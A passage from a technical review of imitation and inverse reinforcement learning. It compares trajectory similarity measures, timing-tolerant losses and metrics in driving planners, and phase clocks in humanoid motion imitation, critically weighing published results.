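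With one demonstration of the laptop task, LESS was significantly more consistent than the Boltzmann model for samples of 10, 30 and 100 alternatives, but the difference disappeared at 300. LESS was also more consistent on the table task, while the task of avoiding the person's body showed a difference only with 1,000 alternatives. When the program used all twelve people's demonstrations at once, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. The paper's explanation is that the Boltzmann model relies mostly on the few demonstrations that have no near-copies, and these tend to point to the same reward. This makes its answer more stable, but the answer may still be wrong.

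In these experiments, similarity depends on a few summary features, such as the distance from the laptop and the sum of squared velocities. Bobu and colleagues note that it could depend on the trajectories themselves. That would require a trajectory divergence. Suppose the three right-hand options are one route driven at three speeds. A pointwise divergence can put them far apart, so LESS treats them as distinct options and predicts 25% for the left. DTW puts them close together, and LESS predicts about 50%. As in the table, the observer would then infer different preferences from the same choice. No experiment has yet compared divergences in this role.

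### How people infer a robot's objective

People also try to infer a machine's objective from its movement. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, studied this with a simulated self-driving car whose objective weighed features such as distance from another car, acceleration and progress towards its goal. They wanted to choose example drives that would teach a passenger how the car behaves, which requires a model of how the passenger learns.

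In their model, the passenger considers many candidate objectives. For each one, the passenger compares the drive on display with the drive that the candidate would have produced in the same traffic. In one version, the passenger rules out a candidate if the two drives are too far apart. In the other, its probability falls smoothly with the distance. Huang and colleagues tried three distances:

| Distance | When two drives are close |
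|---|---|
| Reward-based | The candidate objective scores them almost equally |
| Euclidean | The car is in nearly the same state at each matching time step |
| Strategy-based | Both belong to the same type, such as merging behind the other car |

The Euclidean distance is the pointwise sum divided by the number of steps, so it penalises a car for making the same trip late. The strategy-based distance is zero as long as the car merges on the same side of the other car. Using the reward-based distance with smoothly falling probabilities is equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL, which weights trajectories by exponentiated reward, as the Boltzmann model does.

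For each model, a program picked the examples that should best teach the model's imaginary passenger. Online participants watched these examples and then tried to identify the car's behaviour from four options in each of six new traffic situations. Their score was their stated confidence, counted as negative when they were wrong.

Participants scored highest with examples chosen under the Euclidean distance and lowest with the reward-based one, but the effect of distance was marginal (p = 0.07). Huang and colleagues suggest that people keep considering a candidate objective if it would have produced a similar-looking drive, even if it gives the actual drive a low reward. They also suggest that people notice differences within a strategy, because merging just behind another car gives a different impression from leaving plenty of room.

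The best of five versions, Euclidean distance with outright elimination, did significantly better than a model of a passenger who makes perfect inferences (p = 0.025). But the researchers picked that version after seeing the scores, so that p-value overstates the evidence. It did not significantly beat a set of randomly chosen drives (p = 0.23).

The strategies people had seen had a larger effect, which none of the distances captured. People who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to assume that it always merged in front. They did worse on such situations than people who had seen neither. When the program also showed every strategy, the Euclidean version did beat random examples (p = 0.049), but this would not remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

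This is weak support for pointwise comparison as a model of human inference, because the distances affected participants only through the choice of examples, and none of them stretches time or ignores order. The Euclidean distance may have done best because people attend to where the car is, rather than because they match its movements second by second.

### Similarity measures and human ratings

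A more direct approach is to ask people how similar two movements are and check which measure agrees with them. Dietzel and Martin (2024) did this with dance in *Assessing Similarity Measures for the Evaluation of Human-Robot Motion Correspondence*. A dancer performed a movement and then guided a five-joint robot arm through what felt like the same movement. The researchers trained neural networks on these pairs to translate new dances into arm movements.

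Five dancers or choreographers and seven engineers rated 15 pairs of human and robot movements. The robot performed each of three dances in five versions, one guided by the dancer and one produced by each of four networks. Two networks used implicit behavioural cloning, which scores possible actions and picks a good one, and two were ordinary networks that output an action directly. The table gives average ratings out of 5.

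| Source of the robot's movement | Replicated the movement | Replicated the style | Smoothness | Average of nine questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dancer guiding the arm | 3.67 | 3.89 | 3.72 | 3.63 |
| Implicit cloning 1 | 2.53 | 2.61 | 2.44 | 2.46 |
| Implicit cloning 2 | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.42 | 2.44 |
| Ordinary network 1 | 2.53 | 2.69 | 2.97 | 2.77 |
| Ordinary network 2 | 2.69 | 3.08 | 3.33 | 2.92 |

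Gromov-DTW does not need the two bodies to share coordinates. Both it and its smoothed version gave the ordinary networks clearly better scores than the implicit ones, in agreement with the overall ratings. DTW-GI, which searches for a transformation between the two spaces while it aligns them in time, separated the two types less clearly. Canonical time warping, an older method, gave all four networks nearly the same score. Dietzel and Martin conclude that Gromov-DTW is a promising complement to surveys.

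The agreement rests on one comparison between two types of network, and a measure unrelated to human judgement would agree with the raters half the time. The ratings also differ most on smoothness and least on how well the robot replicated the movement, which is the question that matters here. On that question, one ordinary network tied with one implicit network and scored below the other. Gromov-DTW may therefore have detected jerky motion more than poor correspondence. It would be useful to check whether Gromov-DTW ranks the dancer's guided version above all four networks, as the raters clearly did. A mirrored movement would be another useful test, because Gromov-DTW scores it the same as the original and a person might not.

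The study also compares movements without recovering an objective from them. People might call two movements similar and still think they serve different purposes.

### How far a small modelling error can move the reward

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies what happens when an algorithm is slightly wrong about how people act on their preferences. It defines a behavioural model as a function f that turns any reward into a policy. If the algorithm assumes f but the person follows a different function g and has the true reward R\*, the algorithm observes the policy g(R\*) and returns a reward R for which f(R) = g(R\*).

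The error ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the rewards R and R\* rank all policies in the same order, and 1 if the rankings are opposite. At 0.5 the two rewards are close to unrelated.

A small error in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose a person can take one of two routes and gets 0.01 more reward from the left one. The Boltzmann model predicts that the person goes left 50.25% of the time. If an observer records 49.75% instead, they will infer that the person prefers the right one, an error of 1. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous behavioural model has this problem when any reward function is allowed. Two policies can be arbitrarily close and still come from rewards with almost opposite rankings.

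They also prove that an arbitrarily small mistake in the discount factor, or in the model of how actions change the world, can produce an error of about 0.5. Misjudging how noisy the person's choices are does not harm the ranking.

The theorems are worst-case results, showing that some reward leads to a large error but not that ordinary rewards do. In the two-route example, a robot that picked the wrong route would do the person almost no harm, though one that treated the inferred preference as strong could do more elsewhere.

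Whether the theorems cover a wrong divergence depends on what the divergence does:

- **In a model of human choice,** such as the similarity in LESS, a wrong divergence is a wrong behavioural model, which is the kind of mistake the theorems address. But LESS assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, while the theorems require a policy that depends only on the current state, so they do not apply directly.
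- **As a measure of fit,** as in the keyframe method, the divergence matters most when no cost reproduces the demonstration exactly. The theorems assume that an exact match exists, so they leave this case out. They do imply that a close match between policies is no guarantee of a similar reward.
- **As an imitation reward,** the divergence replaces the inference altogether. The algorithm has no behavioural model to get wrong, and the theorems say nothing about the result.

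A wrong clock is the closest to a case that the theorems cover. Jin and colleagues point out that their time warp becomes part of the model of how the robot moves, so a wrong warp is a wrong model of how actions change the world. However, the theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and allows any reward function, whereas the cart's cost has only one free weight. A clock that is wrong by 10% changes that weight by about a fifth, which is a noticeable error but not a reversal. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of the worst cases, as long as the true reward is still allowed.

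Later work has treated this sensitivity as a reason to learn the behavioural model. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites an earlier proof that an algorithm cannot, in general, infer both a person's reward and their behavioural model from behaviour alone. The cart has a small version of the same problem, because its keyframes fit many combinations of weight and clock. The paper's method learns the link between behaviour and reward from data instead of assuming it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that findings from psychology can make behavioural models more accurate but will never remove every error.

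## Path and timing in driving and humanoid control

Designers of driving and walking systems have to decide how closely the controller should copy the demonstrator's pace. A car has to stay on the right road, but it can usually reach the next junction a few seconds before or after the recorded driver did. A robot doing a backflip has much less freedom in its timing, because gravity determines how long it stays in the air.

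### How waypoints mix route and speed

Many driving planners output waypoints, the positions the car should reach at fixed future times, such as every half second. Training usually minimises the distance between each predicted waypoint and the recorded driver's position at that time. This is an exact-step loss, which is also used to train many robot-arm policies. The mean of these distances, the average displacement error (ADE), is also a common metric for evaluating trained planners.

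Suppose the recorded driver travels at a steady 8 metres per second, about 29 km/h, past a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. The recorded waypoints over two seconds are at 4, 8, 12 and 16 metres. One planner follows the recorded route exactly but brakes for the pedestrian, with waypoints at 3.5, 6, 7.5 and 8 metres. Another keeps the recorded speed but drives 1.5 metres to the left of that route, towards oncoming traffic.

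| Plan | Average displacement error | Distance from the route |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes for the pedestrian | 3.75 m | 0 m |
| Drives too far to the left | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |

ADE ranks the dangerous plan above the cautious one. The gap widens with a longer planning horizon, because after five seconds the stopped car is 32 metres behind the recorded one.

The pointwise sum, DTW and OT (with a mass of 1 per waypoint) all give the braking plan a total error of 15 metres, because the recorded car reaches places that the stopped car never does. A different matching rule would therefore not help. Tolerance for timing lowers the error only if both cars cover the same ground within the plan.

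Some designers therefore have the planner predict the route and the speed separately. The route is a series of points at fixed distances, such as one per metre. The braking plan then has no route error, and its caution counts only as a difference in speed.

### Predicting route and speed separately

Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, compared the two kinds of output in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their expert program always aimed for 29, 18, 7 or 0 km/h. A planner trained to predict waypoints often chose speeds in between. For example, it slowed down at a green light, apparently because the light might turn red.

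Jaeger and colleagues attribute these in-between speeds to the continuous nature of waypoints, which lets the network interpolate between options. The planner's L1 loss alone doesn't explain them, because it favours the median, which would normally be one of the expert's own speeds.

They then trained a planner to predict the route and to assign a probability to each target speed. The table gives the mean driving score and its standard deviation over three training runs. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for infractions. Collisions are per kilometre.

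| Output | Driving score | Collisions with vehicles | Collisions with static objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | 49 ± 8 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Route and most likely speed | 40 ± 1 | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| Route and probability-weighted speed | 50 ± 3 | 0.83 | 0.02 |

Separating route from speed left the driving score about the same, but the car hit fewer static objects such as poles. One likely reason is that points spaced along the route still show which way to steer when the car is slow or stopped. Waypoints that also encode speed all fall on the same spot when the car is stationary, so they give no direction.

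How the planner converted probabilities into a speed mattered more than the output format. If the planner assigns 60% to 29 km/h and 40% to stopping, the most likely speed is 29 km/h and the weighted average is about 17 km/h. The expert never aimed for 17 km/h, but a car at that speed has more time to stop. It makes sense for a loss to treat path and speed differently, because averaging two speeds can prevent a crash, while averaging two routes around a tree leads to one.

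All the cars in this experiment drove below 35 km/h, in lanes without static obstacles. A waypoint planner might do worse when it has to steer around obstacles.

### Three output formats in PlanT 2.0

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, made a broader comparison on harder CARLA routes, which average 12.4 km and include construction sites, accidents and parked cars. Their planner receives the true positions of nearby objects from the simulator, so errors in vision do not affect the results. They tested three formats:

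- **Waypoints only:** eight positions, a quarter of a second apart, determine both steering and speed.
- **Route and speed:** 20 evenly spaced points determine the steering, and a classifier picks the speed.
- **Route and waypoints:** the 20 route points determine the steering, and the eight timed waypoints determine only the speed.

They combined each format with three decoders. A decoder is the part of the network that turns internal features into output points, and the GRU decoders are recurrent networks. The table gives normalised driving scores, and the expert program scores 61.6.

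| Decoder | Waypoints only | Route and speed | Route and waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, one feature vector | 7.4 ± 2.1 | 21.8 ± 2.2 | 20.0 ± 4.0 |
| GRU, one vector per point | 11.3 ± 1.9 | 10.2 ± 4.3 | 24.0 ± 10.5 |
| Linear, one vector per point | 8.1 ± 6.5 | 21.3 ± 8.3 | 28.6 ± 2.9 |
| Mean | 8.9 | 17.8 | 24.2 |

On average, steering by route points at least doubled the score, although route and speed did slightly worse than waypoints with one of the GRU decoders. With the linear decoder, the vehicle collision rate was 0.95 for waypoints, 0.59 for route and speed, and 0.40 for route and waypoints.

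The best format still includes timed waypoints, so the planner learns the expert's timing, but timing errors no longer affect the steering. Gerstenecker and colleagues think timed waypoints also help the planner brake earlier and more smoothly than a single target speed does.

Timed waypoints can also cause mistakes about speed. PlanT 2.0 receives the speed limit but not the car's current speed. When the researchers raised the limit in a scene with a crossing pedestrian, the predicted stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. The planner had apparently learned that cars on fast roads need longer to stop, and it predicted the braking of a car already driving at the limit. A slow-moving car might then stop braking, or even accelerate, to match the predicted positions. Adding the current speed as an input might correct this, but it made the planner worse overall in preliminary tests.

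In another scene, a parked car pulls out in front of the planner. The waypoints extend two seconds ahead, so training targets from before the parked car moved already showed the expert braking, and the planner learned to brake as soon as it recognised the scene. In the simulator, braking early makes the parked car pull out later. This left the planner in a situation absent from its training data, and it predicted 36 km/h with the other car a few metres away.

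### Output, loss and controller change together

Neither comparison isolates the effect of how the loss treats timing. When Jaeger and colleagues switched from waypoints to route and speed, they also replaced a regression loss on positions with a classification loss on speeds, and they could use a simpler controller to turn the output into steering and braking. Any of these changes could have affected the driving score.

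PlanT 2.0 used the same steering and speed controllers for all three formats, which removes one of these explanations. The most informative comparison is between waypoints alone and waypoints plus a route, because both take their speed from the same kind of output. Adding route points raised the score with all three decoders, but it also gave the network an extra training target, which might have improved its internal features. Training on both outputs and then steering by the waypoints would show how much the extra target contributes.

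The size of the effect also differs between the two studies. The formats performed about equally in the earlier one, but waypoints did far worse in PlanT 2.0. The need to steer around obstacles, which makes steering errors matter more, may explain this, but the planners, speeds and scores also differ.

### Displacement error and driving quality

Researchers often compare planners by ADE because it requires only recordings. Such a test is called open-loop, whereas a closed-loop test has the planner drive in a simulator. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have checked whether a low ADE predicts good driving.

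*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for seven planners and reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and closed-loop driving score, which is not significant (p = 0.43). However, the seven pairs of numbers in its table give a correlation of −0.14. Removing the planner with by far the largest error and the lowest driving score changes this to +0.37, so among the other six, a larger error goes with slightly better driving.

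*DriveE2E* (2025) similarly found that the planner with the highest displacement error drove worst, but two stronger planners, UniAD and VAD, ranked in a different order on displacement error than on driving. A very large error is therefore a fair warning of poor driving, but small differences in error are weak evidence of which competent planner drives better.

An open-loop score based on safety rules did much better in Wang and colleagues' study. The PDM score checks whether a plan avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes progress along the route. Its rank correlation with the closed-loop score was 0.90 across eight planners, and the correlation for progress alone was 0.83. Pace therefore matters for driving, but as progress along the route rather than as a match to the recorded driver's position at each moment. Eight planners are too few to give a precise estimate.

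Comparisons within one system support the same conclusion. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) found that a planner's plans were closer to the human trajectory in episodes that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 metres) than in completed ones (2.0 metres). This difference might partly reflect the scenes, because plans for slow, crowded streets cover less distance and have less room for error. More convincingly, adjusting the plans raised the closed-loop scores of two planners by 16.5 and 9.5 points but changed their displacement from the human route by only centimetres, with a slight increase for one of them.

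*Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driving system openpilot, tested pace and path separately. Training the system towards either the human's pace or the human's path made no clear difference to its closed-loop score. Longer imitation produced the lowest displacement error among the similar versions but also added the most at-fault failures.

In another test, the car stopped exactly where the human had stopped and waited just as long, which made no clear difference to the score either. The other simulated cars replayed their recorded movements without reacting, so if the car set off slightly late, the car behind hit it. A simulator like this makes the recorded timing part of the task, even if real traffic would have waited.

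### Displacement error and human judgement

Human ratings are another possible check. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset of rare and difficult driving scenes from Waymo. Raters scored three possible trajectories in each scene from 0 to 10. A planner gets a trajectory's full score if its plan stays within a set distance of that trajectory, and the score falls quickly beyond that distance.

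This rule sets separate limits for errors in timing and path. At 40 km/h or more, a plan may be up to 4 metres ahead of or behind a rated trajectory after three seconds, but only 1 metre to the side. A plan 3 metres behind loses nothing, while one 3 metres to the side keeps only a hundredth of that trajectory's score at that moment, before a minimum score of 4 applies. The rule also allows for several good answers, so if one of the rated trajectories brakes for the pedestrian, a plan that brakes can get full marks even if the recorded driver kept going.

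Across 19 planners, ADE and the rater score were only weakly related. One planner had one of the best ADEs but a much lower rater score than most, and another had a poor ADE but one of the best rater scores. Xu and colleagues did not test a version with equal tolerance in both directions, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from timing and how much from having three reference trajectories instead of one.

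In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked more specifically whether a planner's departure from the expert's trajectory introduces a new danger in 151 of these scenes. Ranking the three planners they tested on this question reversed their ranking by displacement error.

| Planner | Average displacement error over 5 seconds | Scenes with a new danger |
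|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% |

Only three planners were compared, and their errors were within 0.2 metres of each other, so the reversal could be a coincidence. Still, a half-metre error can be harmless or disastrous depending on its direction. Within a single planner, larger displacement went with more danger, so ADE carries some information about safety. The rater score was a worse guide to safety, and 40% of the plans in its top group still introduced a danger. Labelling required expertise, since people outside the research team agreed with each other less often.

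Poutine's developers trained it with the rater score as a reward, and it had the best rater score of the methods that Xu and colleagues describe. Yet when Sun and colleagues tested their own reimplementation of Poutine, it introduced dangers most often. A planner can evidently do well on both displacement and the measure it was trained on without driving safely.

These studies are strong evidence against using ADE alone, but its treatment of timing is only one possible reason it falls short. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives several others. An open-loop test includes only situations the expert reached, so it does not show how a planner recovers from its own mistakes. It also omits other drivers' reactions and the controller that turns a plan into movement.

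### Imitation with and without a clock

Designers of animated characters and humanoid robots face the same choice, and two well-known systems make it in opposite ways.

*DeepMimic* (2018) trains a simulated character to copy a recorded movement such as a backflip. A clock called the phase runs from 0 at the start of the recording to 1 at the end, and the character receives it as an input. At every step, the reward compares the character with the recording at the current phase:

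r = 0.65 r_pose + 0.1 r_velocity + 0.15 r_hands and feet + 0.1 r_centre of mass

Each term is 1 for an exact match and falls exponentially with the squared error. For example, the term for hands and feet is exp(−40 × the sum of their squared distances in metres). A character that walks perfectly at 1 metre per second, but a fifth of a second late, is 20 cm behind. If its hands and feet are all 20 cm out of place, that term drops from 1 to 0.002. The recording sets when each pose should happen, and the learner can choose only how to move its joints to produce it, though an added task reward can pull it slightly away from the recorded poses.

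The clock also helps with training because each attempt can begin at a random point in the recording, since the phase specifies which pose comes next. A character learning a backflip can practise the landing before it has mastered the jump. If it always started from the ground, jumping would at first only lead to falls and a lower return than staying put.

*AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) does not require the character to stay synchronised with a reference motion. As in GAIL, the character receives a reward when a classifier labels its behaviour as the expert's. *AMP* calls this the style reward. The classifier's input is limited to transitions from one state to the next. A separate reward specifies the task, such as walking to a target and punching it.

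The style reward therefore leaves open which recorded movements the character uses, in which order and for how long. It constrains local speed more, because two consecutive states show how fast the body is moving, and a slow-motion walk would look different from the recordings. The style reward can't specify a whole task, because a character could earn a high reward by repeating one convincing part of a recording forever. This is why Peng and colleagues supply the goal separately.

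### DTW for judging rough demonstrations

In *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations*, Li, Vlastelica and colleagues (2022) used a similar classifier without a separate task reward. A person carried a four-legged robot through movements such as a leap and a backflip while the system recorded the motion of its body but not its legs. To discourage the robot from repeating one easy part of a movement, the classifier could take longer stretches of motion as input, up to 16 steps, or about a third of a second, for the backflip.

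The timing of the robot's attempts differed greatly from that of the hand-held demonstrations, which made exact-step error an unsuitable measure. Li and colleagues used DTW for evaluation, but not for training. They compared their method with a least-squares classifier based on AMP and with a robot that stood still.

| DTW distance | Their method | Least-squares classifier | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
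| Leap | 132 | 155 | 216 |
| Wave-like walk | 247 | 231 | 460 |
| Standing up on the hind legs | 351 | 678 | 494 |
| Backflip | 477 | 814 | 878 |

On the stand-up task, a robot that never moved was closer to the demonstration in DTW distance than one trained with the least-squares classifier. DTW distances are hard to interpret without this kind of baseline. In a separate test with simulated demonstrations, Li and colleagues' method also scored higher on a hand-written task reward for standing up and for the backflip, which is better evidence than DTW distance that the robot had learned the skill.

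They note that DTW still needs a suitable distance between states and a choice of how much warping to allow, and that both may depend on the task. They also note that a demonstration performed by hand may be physically impossible for the robot, in which case the closest achievable movement may not be the best.

### AdaMimic: a clock the robot can adjust

*Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdaMimic, which keeps the clock but lets the robot change the clock's speed. The system starts from one recorded movement, such as a 0.2-metre jump, and edits a few keyframes to set target heights between 0.05 and 0.6 metres. A fixed clock cannot work for all of these jumps, because a body that rises 0.2 metres is in the air for about 0.40 seconds and one that rises 0.6 metres for about 0.70 seconds.

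Training has two stages. The robot first learns to follow the edited movement at a fixed pace. It is rewarded at every step for matching the recorded joint movements, but only at the keyframes for being in the right place. The second stage freezes this policy and trains two additions, one that speeds up or slows down the clock and one that corrects the robot's actions to suit the new pace. The clock can slow to a quarter of its normal rate but cannot stop or run backwards, so the order of the movement stays fixed.

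The table compares versions in simulation. "Hard" cases require larger changes to the recorded movement, and the keyframe error is an average over all cases.

| Method | Keyframe error | Success, easy | Success, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaMimic, fixed clock (stage one only) | 200 mm | 96.7% | 75.2% |
| AdaMimic, both stages | 95 mm | 99.6% | 74.2% |
| DeepMimic, original movement | 352 mm | 92.6% | 81.0% |
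| DeepMimic, edited movements | 134 mm | 95.8% | 74.8% |
| DeepMimic, edited movements, adjustable clock | 183 mm | 93.7% | 70.0% |
| AMP with keyframe reward, no clock | 230 mm | 95.5% | 70.3% |
| AMP with keyframe reward and clock | 178 mm | 96.8% | 62.3% |

The second stage halved the keyframe error but hardly changed the success rate, partly because an attempt fails only if the average body error exceeds a metre at some keyframe. Under this loose criterion, a robot that ignored the requested change and repeated the original movement succeeded in 81% of the hard cases, more than AdaMimic did. The keyframe error is therefore the more useful measure here.

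An adjustable clock does not always help. Adding one to DeepMimic raised its keyframe error from 134 to 183 mm and lowered its success rate. AdaMimic also did badly when the first policy kept changing during the second stage, with an error of 214 mm. Huang and colleagues attribute this to harder optimisation. That is plausible, because the robot has to learn a movement while its timing keeps changing, and so may not find the better movements that adjustable timing could allow.

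The AMP rows show the effect of a clock more directly. Adding the phase made the robot more accurate but lowered its success rate on hard cases from 70.3% to 62.3%. Only precision clearly improved, although Huang and colleagues say that adaptability did too.

On a real humanoid, AdaMimic succeeded in 28 of 30 hard attempts across five tasks, compared with 22 for the fixed-clock version. Both succeeded in 29 of 30 easy attempts. This suggests that adjusting the pace helps most when the movement has to change a lot, but the second stage also corrects the robot's actions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing.

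### MotionSkill: changing only the timing signal

In *MotionSkill*, Niu, Han and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of timing in trained walking controllers for four simulated two-legged robots. They varied only when each controller received the phase of a demonstrated walk, keeping its weights, commanded speed and starting position the same. In one condition, the controller received the phase once at the start and then relied on its own clock. In the other, it received the current phase before every action.

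The demonstrated walk played at 0.8 times its recorded speed for ten seconds and then at 1.2 times. Niu and colleagues correlated the distance between the robot's feet with the distance between the demonstrator's feet at matching times.

| Robot | Correlation, own clock | Correlation, continuous phase | Success, own clock | Success, continuous phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 100% | 100% |
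| T1 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0% | 100% |
| Apollo | −0.14 | 0.89 | 100% | 100% |
| Berkeley | 0.10 | 0.76 | 100% | 100% |

The robots could have walked well despite the near-zero correlations. If a robot's clock runs at the recorded rate while the demonstrator walks at 0.8 times that rate, the robot takes five strides for every four of the demonstrator's. Their feet drift in and out of step, and the correlation averages about zero. Three of the four robots still completed every trial this way. The measure compares the feet at matching times, so it favours the controller that receives the demonstrator's clock.

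Other results suggest that the timing signal also had a real effect on walking. All four robots followed the commanded speed more closely with continuous phase. T1 had ended up behind its starting position in all five trials with its own clock, but it walked forwards in all five with continuous phase.

When the demonstrated walk kept a constant rhythm, a continuous signal helped much less. Two of the robots followed the rhythm closely with their own clocks, G1 did slightly better with its own clock, and only Apollo clearly benefited from the continuous signal. A single synchronisation at the start can be enough if the demonstrator's pace never changes.
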